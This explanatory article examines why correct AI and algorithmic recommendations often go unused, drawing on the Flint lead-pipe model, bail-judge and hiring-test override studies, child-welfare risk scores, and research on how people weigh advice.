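# Human adoption as a bottleneck on the benefits of AI advice

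## From a correct recommendation to a benefit

Human adoption is a bottleneck on the benefits of AI advice when an AI system recommends the right action and the people who could take it do not. Software now recommends drug doses, loan decisions and places to dig for water pipes, but a person or an organization usually still decides what to do. A correct recommendation has no benefit if nobody follows it. Psychologists, doctors and economists have studied parts of this problem for decades, but most of their evidence comes from systems far simpler than today's language models.

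In 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the water supply of Flint, Michigan, to the Flint River without proper corrosion control, and lead began to leach from the pipes that connect houses to the water main. Nobody knew which houses had lead pipes, because the city's records were incomplete and often wrong. A volunteer team of computer scientists trained a model on property data, old maps, water tests and the results of earlier digs to estimate the probability of a hazardous pipe at every address. According to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), crews inspected 8,833 homes through 2017, generally following the model once it was available, and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%.

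Then the city hired a large engineering firm, AECOM, which did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018 its contractors had explored 10,531 properties and found 1,567 pipes to replace, a hit rate of 15%. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares the firm's digs with the predictions the model had made before the year began. In the voting precinct with the most digs, the model had predicted a hit rate of 14%, and 417 digs found almost no hazardous pipes. In another, where the model had predicted 84%, the firm dug only 58 times and found a hazardous pipe almost every time. Replacing a pipe cost $5,000, and a dig that found a harmless pipe cost $3,000. Including the digs that found harmless pipes, each replacement therefore cost about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%.

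The city had its reasons. Route Fifty describes a mayor under pressure from residents who saw crews dig up a neighbor's yard and skip theirs, and a project manager at AECOM who doubted that people would trust a computer model's prediction that their water was safe. The handover had also gone badly. The firm's contract came months late, and the project manager did not answer five emails from one of the modelers. Webb and colleagues built the model, so they are not neutral judges of it. Some fall in the hit rate was likely anyway, since the earlier crews had worked where lead was densest, but that does not explain why the firm dug most in the areas where the model predicted the least lead.

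After an environmental group sued, the city had to go back to the model in 2019, and the hit rate climbed nearly to its old level. Crews removed the last known lead line in use on July 31, 2026, according to the state environment department's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (EGLE, 2026). By then they had dug at almost 32,000 properties to replace about 11,600 lines. A city that ends up checking nearly every house saves little on wasted digs, but digging in the order the model predicted could still have rid thousands of Flint families of their lead pipes a year or more sooner.

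### The terms and the chain

An *AI advisor* is an AI system that recommends an action, which a person or organization then decides whether to take. Flint's model was one, although it produced only probabilities. *Adoption* is the decision to use an AI advisor at all, and AECOM decided against it. *Uptake* is the share of an advisor's recommendations that people act on. It can be low even after adoption, as when a hospital buys a system and its doctors dismiss nearly all its recommendations. An *override* is a single decision that goes against the recommendation, such as sending a crew to a street the model rated at 5%. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through an economy or profession over time. Here it would mean other American cities adopting such models to find their own lead lines, of which the country has about 6 million.

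Several steps lie between a correct recommendation and a benefit, and each can fail separately. The organization has to provide the advisor. The person has to consult it, accept its recommendation and carry it out. Then the action has to work. Researchers have tended to study acceptance, because it is easy to measure in a laboratory where everyone sees the advice. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and co-authors, 2025) points out that before a professional can accept advice, an organization has to choose to buy and deploy the tool, and the professional has to choose to keep consulting it. The paper reports interviews about the second choice with 16 people in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector. Their reasons fell into four groups: the professional's own background, beliefs about the tool, consequences for the professional (liability, workload) and consequences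 for others. The interviews can identify reasons, but 16 are too few to show how common each one is.

Because the steps come one after another, their losses compound. The shares in this table are invented. Each is the share of cases that pass a step, out of those that passed the step before. The last column gives the result if that step were perfect and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Share that passes | Benefit that arrives if this step alone were perfect |
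|---|---|---|
| The organization provides the advisor (access) | 0.8 | 19% |
| The person consults it (consultation) | 0.6 | 25% |
| The person accepts the recommendation (acceptance) | 0.5 | 30% |
| The person carries it out in full (execution) | 0.7 | 22% |
| The action works (accuracy) | 0.9 | 17% |

Multiplied together, the five shares give 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.15, so only about 15% of the possible benefit arrives, even though no single step looks disastrous. Raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99, which removes nine errors in ten, would bring the total to about 17%. Raising acceptance from 0.5 to 0.75 instead would bring it to about 23%. Improving accuracy adds little here only because accuracy started high. If the advisor were right 30% of the time, better engineering could more than triple the benefit, and persuading more users to accept its advice would do little good.

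The example also assumes that wrong advice does no harm. If following a wrong recommendation does as much harm as following a right one does good, the starting total is about 13%, and it rises to 16% with better accuracy or 20% with better acceptance. Improving acceptance still helps more, but by a smaller margin. In fields where one bad recommendation can kill someone, improving accuracy could easily help more.

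Medicine had a version of this chain long before it had AI advisors. Glasziou and Haynes (2005), in *The paths from research to improved health outcomes*, observe that doctors often go years ignoring research that ought to change their practice. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the route from research to patient as a leaky pipe, with losses possible at each of seven steps. The clinician must know of the finding, accept it, apply it to the right patients, be able to deliver the treatment and remember to do so. The patient must then agree to the treatment and stick to it. The last two steps also matter for AI advice, because the person who accepts a recommendation is often not the one who has to follow it.

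Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and followed them through four stages, from being aware of a guideline to agreeing with it, adopting it and adhering to it. Doctors dropped away at every stage, and median adherence was 34%. Keeping 76% of cases at each of four steps would be enough to produce that figure. The largest loss came between adoption and adherence for drug recommendations, but between awareness and agreement for advice on the general management of patients, so a remedy that works on one kind of advice may do nothing for another.

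Multiplying the rates can give the wrong total when the steps are not independent. Suppose a hospital learns that 60% of its doctors consult the advisor and, from a separate survey of all its doctors, that 50% would accept its recommendations. Multiplying gives 30% who do both. But if the willing doctors are all among those who consult it, the true figure is 50%, and about 25% of the benefit arrives instead of 15%. Acceptance can also depend on whether the advice is right. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right and a person accepts 50, a good judge could accept only right ones, but a bad judge could accept all ten wrong ones, and then only 80% of the accepted advice would be right. People might also trust a more accurate advisor more. If the rise in accuracy to 0.99 lifted acceptance from 0.5 to 0.6, 20% of the benefit would arrive rather than 17%.

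### Other reasons why automation is slow

When AI changes little in a field, unused correct advice is only one possible explanation. It helps to consider five factors separately: the system's performance, the difficulty of verifying and trusting its work, a preference for humans, delays in adoption, and protectionism.

Poor performance means that the system cannot yet do the task, so there is no correct advice to waste. How much this explains depends on the date. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whether models can do everyday professional work is less settled. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models averaged 65% when the research group Epoch AI graded them on its own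 staff's tasks. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The next obstacles are verification and trust. The system may well be right, but the person has no practical way to check, or fears a rare and spectacular failure of a kind no human colleague would commit. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of computer code, far more than anyone could read, but Williams reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step by the following day using proof-checking programs. Few recommendations can be checked in any comparable way. A defense lawyer whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed complained that courts now receive a computed score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, where they used to hear from probation officers and other experts.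 Lawyers can cross-examine an expert about the reasoning behind an estimate, which they can't do with a score.

Sometimes people prefer a human. A patient who wants to discuss a cancer treatment with a doctor, even if software would give the same answer, is not making an error that better software would fix. Adoption lag, which is probably very common, occurs when a system works and nobody objects to it, but nobody with the authority and time has set it up. Slow adoption by government agencies is largely of this kind. Protectionism is deliberate, as when a profession lobbies for a rule that a licensed human must do the work, or a legislature keeps such a rule for political reasons, although the human adds nothing to the result.

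Real cases mix these. Flint had a trust problem (residents who would not believe a model) and a lot of lag (the late contract, the unanswered emails). It also had a conflict between goals, which fits none of the five very well. The mayor wanted every household to be certain about its own pipe and every ward to see crews at work, while the model's advice served the goal of finding the most lead with the fewest digs. Advice that is correct for one goal can go unused because the person in charge has another, and an outsider who sees only the unused advice may mistake this for irrationality.

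### Knowing that the advice was correct

Often nobody can tell that advice was correct until later, if at all. In 2018, crews did no digging in the Flint precinct with the highest predicted hit rate, 93%, so Webb and colleagues could list a prediction for it but no result. The model's record elsewhere makes it very likely that the lead was there, but ignoring the recommendation also meant that nobody collected the evidence that could have shown that ignoring it was a mistake. A crew can dig there the next year, but in other fields the missing result can never be observed. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment will not find out how the same patient would have done on the other.

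The word "correct" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a recommendation turned out well, or that it was the better choice given what anyone could have known at the time. A house with an 80% chance of a lead pipe is a good place to dig even if the pipe turns out to be copper. Someone who judges advice by results alone will call that recommendation wrong, and will sometimes praise an override that was only lucky. Judging by what was knowable at the time is fairer but harder, because someone has to reconstruct it.

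Stories of ignored advice deserve some suspicion because people tell them when the advice turned out to be right, and few remember the confident recommendations that a manager rightly ignored. Better evidence comes from experiments where the researcher already knows the right answer, or from trials that randomly assign the advisor and measure both the decision and the final outcome, as researchers did with AI advice in Kenyan clinics.

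### Why it matters for long-term strategy

A city with bad pipes loses money and time when good advice goes unused. Some people who work on the long-term risks of AI think the stakes could be much higher, because they count on AI advice to help society through the changes that AI itself will bring. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote in 2025 for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that advanced AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, leaving governments months for decisions that used to take years. The same technology could supply tools for making those decisions well. Some would help people see what is true and what is coming, for instance by checking facts or forecasting a policy's effects. Others would help rival groups reach agreements and verify that everyone keeps them.

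Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that companies will build most useful tools eventually, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But when AI is improving fast, a few months could determine whether a tool that reduces a danger arrives before the capability that creates that danger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe) should already focus on this. 80,000 Hours is more cautious and wants perhaps a few hundred people in the field for now.

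The objections Qureshi considers are mostly about whether anyone should build the tools. One is that the market may build them anyway. Qureshi replies that the market offers little incentive to build tools for ethical reasoning or for forecasts that aren't profitable. Another is that work on forecasting and planning may speed up dangerous AI. Qureshi suggests choosing safer projects, such as fact-checking, and adds that this work is small compared with the billions already going into AI. A third is that bad actors could use the tools. Qureshi guesses that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed coordination, and that malice is comparatively rare.

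Both pieces discuss only briefly whether anyone in power would listen. 80,000 Hours notes that the technology behind the mRNA vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020, and it lists helping key institutions use the new tools as work worth doing. Forethought acknowledges that the main obstacle for some tools will have nothing to do with AI, and recommends better interfaces, trusted brands and institutions that have prepared in advance. In the terms of the table, most of the effort would go into building advisors and making them good, and much less into the steps between good advice and its benefits.

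That looks like the wrong proportion, given the examples that motivate the hope. 80,000 Hours opens with institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19. In both cases somebody had given the correct advice. A forecast that was harder to dispute or arrived sooner might have helped a little, but the larger failure came after the forecast. The problem is worse for coordination tools, because every party to an agreement must accept the tool that monitors it. If each government independently has a 50% chance of accepting, the chance that all accept is 25% for two governments and 12.5% for three.

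Building these tools is still reasonable despite these obstacles. Nobody can use an advisor that doesn't exist, and the whole effort might be worthwhile if even a few institutions listened at the right moment. But the benefits depend on decision-makers using the advice under time pressure, on questions where nobody can check the answer until it is too late to change course.

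## When a person should override the advisor, and what happens when they do

A person should override the advisor when they know something that it did not take into account and that makes its recommendation wrong. In the 1950s, psychologists began studying how well people recognize these cases. The advisor was then an equation that a clerk could work out by hand.

For his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies in which trained professionals and a statistical formula had predicted the same thing, such as who would break parole or do well in training. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies and found the formula almost always equal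 or better. Both methods can start from the same facts, which may include an interviewer's own ratings. A professional then thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while a formula weights a given fact the same way in every case.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to ties. Even when the two are about equally accurate, there is reason to use the formula, since it costs almost nothing to run.

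### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should override the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in its data. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%.

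Many facts that the advisor did not use, such as a job applicant's firm handshake or a defendant's sullen look, can seem decisive to the person who sees them even when they are not. An override is justified when the person's private information (whatever they know that the advisor did not use) outweighs the advisor's advantage in accuracy.

A person who learns a fact the advisor didn't have can use probability theory to decide whether to override it. Let *p* be the probability, on the advisor's data, that its recommendation is the better choice, so the odds in its favor are *p*/(1 − *p*). Let *r* be how many times more likely the new fact is when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. The new odds are the old odds divided by *r*. If wrongly following and wrongly overriding are equally bad, the person should override when *r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). Overriding an advisor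 that is 90% sure therefore requires an *r* above 9, and overriding one that is 99% sure requires an *r* above 99. If wrongly following is *k* times as bad as wrongly overriding, the person can divide the threshold by *k*.

To apply the test to an example with invented numbers, suppose a crew like those in Flint has time for one more dig this week. The model gives one house a 90% chance of having a lead pipe and the next house on the list a 70% chance. The owner of the first house then produces a receipt for a new copper line. Suppose 40% of owners with copper pipes could show such a receipt, as could 2% of owners with lead pipes, because a contractor never finished the work. Then *r* is 20, the odds of lead fall from 9 to 0.45, and the probability falls to 31%, so the crew should go to the other house. If the foreman had noticed only that the first house looked recently renovated, and renovation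 was twice as common at copper houses, the probability would still be 82% and the crew should dig there. A fact should change the plan only if its *r* is above about 4, which is enough to bring the first house below 70%.

The arithmetic assumes that the fact is new to the advisor. If the advisor had already used the city's renovation permits, the foreman would be counting the same evidence twice.

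A single override can succeed by luck, so researchers judge a person's overrides together. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation gains one correct decision, and overriding a right recommendation loses one. Overrides therefore help only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. The table shows what a person who overrides ten cases in a hundred must do to pass that threshold with advisors of different quality.

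| Correct recommendations per 100 cases | Correct decisions if the person picks the ten overrides at random | How much more common errors must be among the overridden cases than overall, to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 74 | 2.5 times |
| 90 | 82 | 5 times |
| 95 | 86 | 10 times |
| 99 | 89 | 50 times |

When a person does no better than chance at spotting errors, their overrides worsen a good advisor's results more than a mediocre one's. A person whose overrides improved on last year's system may need to be four times as good at finding errors to improve on this year's system.

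### Judges who depart from the score

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. These decisions make a good test because they are quick and common, and because in many places the law allows them to serve only a narrow purpose, such as making sure the defendant returns to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases and simulated using it in place of the judges. At the judges' own jailing rate, the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study compares people and a formula working separately, as Meehl did.

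Anyone making such a comparison has to deal with missing outcomes. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Outcomes are recorded only for the people someone chose to release, hire or treat, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. Flint likewise had no outcomes for the precinct where nobody dug.

The gap can badly distort a comparison. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low risk score. A judge jails 20 who seem dangerous in person, 10 of whom would have committed a crime if released. Of the 80 the judge releases, 8 commit a crime. If an algorithm released all 100, 18 would commit a crime. But a researcher who looks only at the released defendants sees a crime rate of 10% and assumes the algorithm would match it, because the data leave out the 10 people the judge was right to jail.

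Judges differ in leniency, but chance largely determines which cases they get. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to test an algorithm against strict judges. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have jailed, so those people's outcomes are on record. The researchers could start with everyone the lenient judges released, let the algorithm jail the riskiest until its release rate matched a strict judge's, and compare the remaining crime with the crime under the strict judge.

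*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

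A judge may override the score simply because they are more reluctant to jail people than its designers were. It would be unfair to count that difference in values as an error, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is how often the 80% with the lowest scores would miss court or get arrested if released. A judge whose released defendants do so less often has beaten the algorithm.

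Some of the low-scoring defendants were jailed, so the benchmark also has a selective labels problem. Cases were again assigned to judges largely by chance, so the researchers could compare judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released. They measured how misconduct in this group rose with a judge's release rate, then extrapolated to a hypothetical judge who releases all of them. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants.

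When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing which cases to override at random.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the difference seems to come from how they used information outside the score. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

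Letting only the good judges override the score would be hard, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably. Age, politics and experience don't help identify them either. The one visible difference is that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

All this assumes that the judges' only goal is to prevent misconduct. A judge who quietly spares the parents of small children would look unskilled by this measure. But the law in that city forbids such considerations, and the results hold when the researchers count only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Other goals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though some judges may still have them.

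These judges also had little chance to learn anything beyond what the report told them. They generally decided from it before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing that followed usually took less than five minutes. The report did contain some facts that the score ignored, such as a note that the defendant was homeless or had threatened a witness. With more time on each case, more of the judges might have found a fact that justified overriding the score.

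### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers, who met the people they hired, saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. These firms struggled to keep workers (the median hire left after 99 days), so the study's main measure of a good hire was time in the job. Introducing the test increased that time by about 25%.

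To measure overrides, the researchers counted every time a manager hired a yellow or red applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. They divided this count by the most exceptions the applicant pool allowed, since a manager who sees only green applicants cannot make any. The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with a rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Locations where managers made many exceptions also gained much less from the test.

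Managers who made more exceptions to the test had worse hires, which suggests that they did not make exceptions only when they knew better. But this compares managers with each other, and an individual exception may still have been right. The firms' records also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after three green ones had declined the job looks, in the data, like one who overruled the test.

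Selective labels are harder to deal with here than in the courts, because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by tracking how long applicants stayed if a manager passed them over but the same firm hired them in a later month. Green applicants hired late stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The passed-over yellow and green applicants stayed 12% to 14% longer than red applicants hired as exceptions. These comparisons leave out applicants who were never hired, and they may have been weaker.

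The researchers found no sign that exceptions were more productive, as they might have been if the managers were looking for something other than loyalty, though they had output per hour for only about a quarter of the hires. The managers were recruiters who mostly did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

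Some medical evidence supports that warning. In one study that Angelova and colleagues cite, most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients. Doctors have strong reasons to choose well for themselves and their families, so some of those departures probably reflect knowledge that the guidelines leave out.

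### Screeners who caught a faulty score

In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the workers on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call about possible abuse or neglect. The workers decide whether to send an investigator. The tool flagged a case for investigation if the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about the families, so the tool had displayed wrong scores.

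The fault had shown false scores to people protecting children, which no ethics board would approve as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what the workers did. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers, who could not see the true score, investigated almost 60% of those where it was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated the highest-risk cases about as often even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

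They did less well with scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. So they noticed some of the errors, but they still sent investigators to most of the families that the working tool would not have flagged. At lower scores, there was little sign that they caught overestimates.

The benchmark in these comparisons is another score from the same tool, which could also be wrong about the child. Later events give some reassurance. When workers investigated cases in the 11-to-15 range whose scores were too low, the agency went on to provide services in more than half of them, compared with 15% of other cases in that range. Selective labels limit this evidence too, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they didn't visit.

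De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they could still consult the caller's account and the original records, including the family history that the tool had misread as zero, and partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether someone trained with the score on the screen from the first day would have noticed the errors, and this question matters more as the people who remember working without the tool retire.

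In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalyzed the data using regression, which compares cases while holding other differences constant. They again found that workers mostly overrode the faulty scores appropriately, but they also found slight over-reliance in cases where closing the file required a supervisor's approval. A rule that makes overrides harder will stop some bad ones, but here it seems to have stopped some good ones too.

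Not every professional can spot a corrupted recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues mention a study from Maryland, where human errors had led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount the ones that were too harsh, but when the recommendation for a violent offense was too lenient, they became more lenient too.

The Allegheny workers outperformed a broken tool. Overriding a working one is harder, and the best evidence on that comes from a randomized trial in another American county, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five social workers. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score that predicted the risk of foster care from past records. Teams looked up the score in at least 73% of decisions for these families. Children in the selected families later had 21% fewer hospital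 admissions for injuries than children in the control group.

This trial largely avoids the selective-labels problem, because hospital records cover a child whether or not anyone investigated the family. Teams with the score chose different families to investigate at each level of risk, but they investigated no more families overall and no more high-scoring children than teams without it. They therefore did not achieve their result by obeying the score. Among the children they investigated, the share with an injury that the investigator discovered was five percentage points higher than in the control group, where it was 6%.

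Grimon and Mills think that the workers were judging something slightly different from what the score measured. A family with a long record may have a high score even though another visit would change nothing, while a family with a shorter record may need a visit now because of a recent change. The teams' notes fit this explanation, since they mentioned custody, siblings and what had changed more often when the score was available. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

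This suggests a kind of private information that Meehl's example leaves out. The person may know nothing more than the advisor about the outcome it predicts, but understand that it is the wrong outcome to predict for the decision. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast of foster care, for example, a team would not know where a visit would do the most good.

The study has limitations. The finding that teams with the score beat the score alone comes from statistical estimates, because the law did not allow a third group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The score may have helped partly by reminding teams to look at the family's history, whatever number it displayed. The analysis also leaves out 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that did not use the tool. That choice is defensible, but the researchers made it after an earlier version had included those children.

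Parole officers' overrides may also be useful. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) compared parolees who were near the score thresholds between supervision levels and were assigned to officers by chance. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer parolees reoffended. This may not reflect good judgment, since closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone. Testing the officers' judgment would require comparing their choices with the same amount of extra supervision assigned by score or by lottery.

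### What a person adds to a better advisor

The formulas in most of these studies were simple. The bail score, for example, added up points for things like age and prior arrests. A stronger advisor makes fewer errors for a person to catch, so adding a person may no longer improve the result.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

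The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so the AI did better without human involvement. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the advice is wrong. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to override the AI.

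The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so their averages are out of date. They tested AI systems much weaker than those of 2026, often with people recruited online for a few minutes. The dependence on relative skill may last longer, because it follows from the arithmetic of overrides. If it does, each improvement in AI will move more tasks from the group where people are more accurate to the group where the AI is. A person with a veto may still be worth having to guard against rare disasters, which barely affect average accuracy.

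Radiology is a harder test because radiologists are highly trained and can have relevant information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the image. The history improved the radiologists' readings, as expected. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

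The researchers compared each radiologist's conclusion with the one they would have reached by combining the same information correctly. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same image as their reading.

The second error, double counting, is easy to make. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds, sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%. The AI also reports 70%. Combining the two estimates would give about 84% if they were based on separate evidence, but the answer is still 70% if both were based on the same shadow. Usually the evidence partly overlaps, and the radiologist can't tell how much. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not fix both errors, because underweighting the AI makes people override it too much, while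 double counting makes them too confident when it agrees with them.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should usually send each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI help. The AI in the experiment is now old. A better one should be given more of the cases, but it would not by itself correct how people combine its answer with their own.

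People also reject advice for reasons unrelated to the case. Sometimes they discount a recommendation because an algorithm made it, which is called algorithm aversion, and sometimes they worry about how following it will look to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator would decide who got a second, better-paid job. When the evaluator could see only a worker's accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the figure fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

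The workers accepted fewer recommendations without becoming more selective about which ones, which is equivalent to the random overrides in the table. Their worry was reasonable. When Almog later had workers rate one another, with pay that depended only on the other person's future accuracy, they lowered their ratings slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer.

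A person who has information that a language model lacks can add it and ask again, an option that the judges, recruiters and hotline workers in these studies did not have. Meehl's equation had no entry for a broken leg, so the only way to use that fact was to overrule the equation. With a language model, the person supplies the fact and the advisor does the weighing, which people did badly in the courts and the radiology experiment. This should work best for facts that are easy to put into words and check, like a receipt for a copper pipe. It would help less with a social worker's sense that something in a caller's voice was wrong, and a person determined to have their way could keep adding facts until the recommendation changed.

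## How people weigh advice, and when they reject it because it comes from an algorithm

An override is all or nothing, but a person who receives a number as advice can also move part of the way toward it. Psychologists measure how far people move with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates something, sees an advisor's estimate of the same thing and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the distance the participant moved, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

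weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. If someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees an estimate of 163 and settles on 149, they have moved 6 of the 20 pounds, so their weight of advice is 0.30. The measure is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

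Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as 0, which slightly raises the average weight. Averages can also hide differences between people. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or that four people in ten adopt it fully and the other six ignore it.

Across 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice was 0.39. In many of these experiments the advisor was another participant. The average rose to 0.48 when the advisor's description suggested high quality, and fell to 0.32 when it suggested low quality. Age, sex and national culture made no detectable difference. The true average may be a little lower, because some studies that found low weights may have gone unpublished.

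Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the advisor is. If the person's errors and the advisor's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the typical size of the person's error and *a* is the typical size of the advisor's. The table applies this formula to four advisors.

| Advisor's typical error, relative to the person's | Best weight of advice | Share of the person's error that remains at the best weight | Share that remains at a weight of 0.39 |
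|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.20 | 89% | 99% |
| The same | 0.50 | 71% | 72% |
| Half as large | 0.80 | 45% | 64% |
| A quarter as large | 0.94 | 24% | 62% |

Someone who moves their estimate 39% of the way toward the advice loses almost no accuracy if the advisor is as good as they are. But they lose a lot if the advisor is much better, because most of the error in the final estimate then comes from their own initial estimate.

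People discount human advice partly because they know why they made their own estimate but usually not why the advisor made a different one. They also tend to overrate their own judgment compared with other people's. And they may give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the chance of good advice, which would explain why they treat an unknown advisor almost as warily as a poor one.

### What counts as algorithm aversion

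MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines the term as any reluctance, conscious or not, to accept what an algorithm recommends. That definition includes the hotline workers in Allegheny County who ignored false risk scores, as well as anyone who gives software's advice the same modest weight they would give a colleague's.

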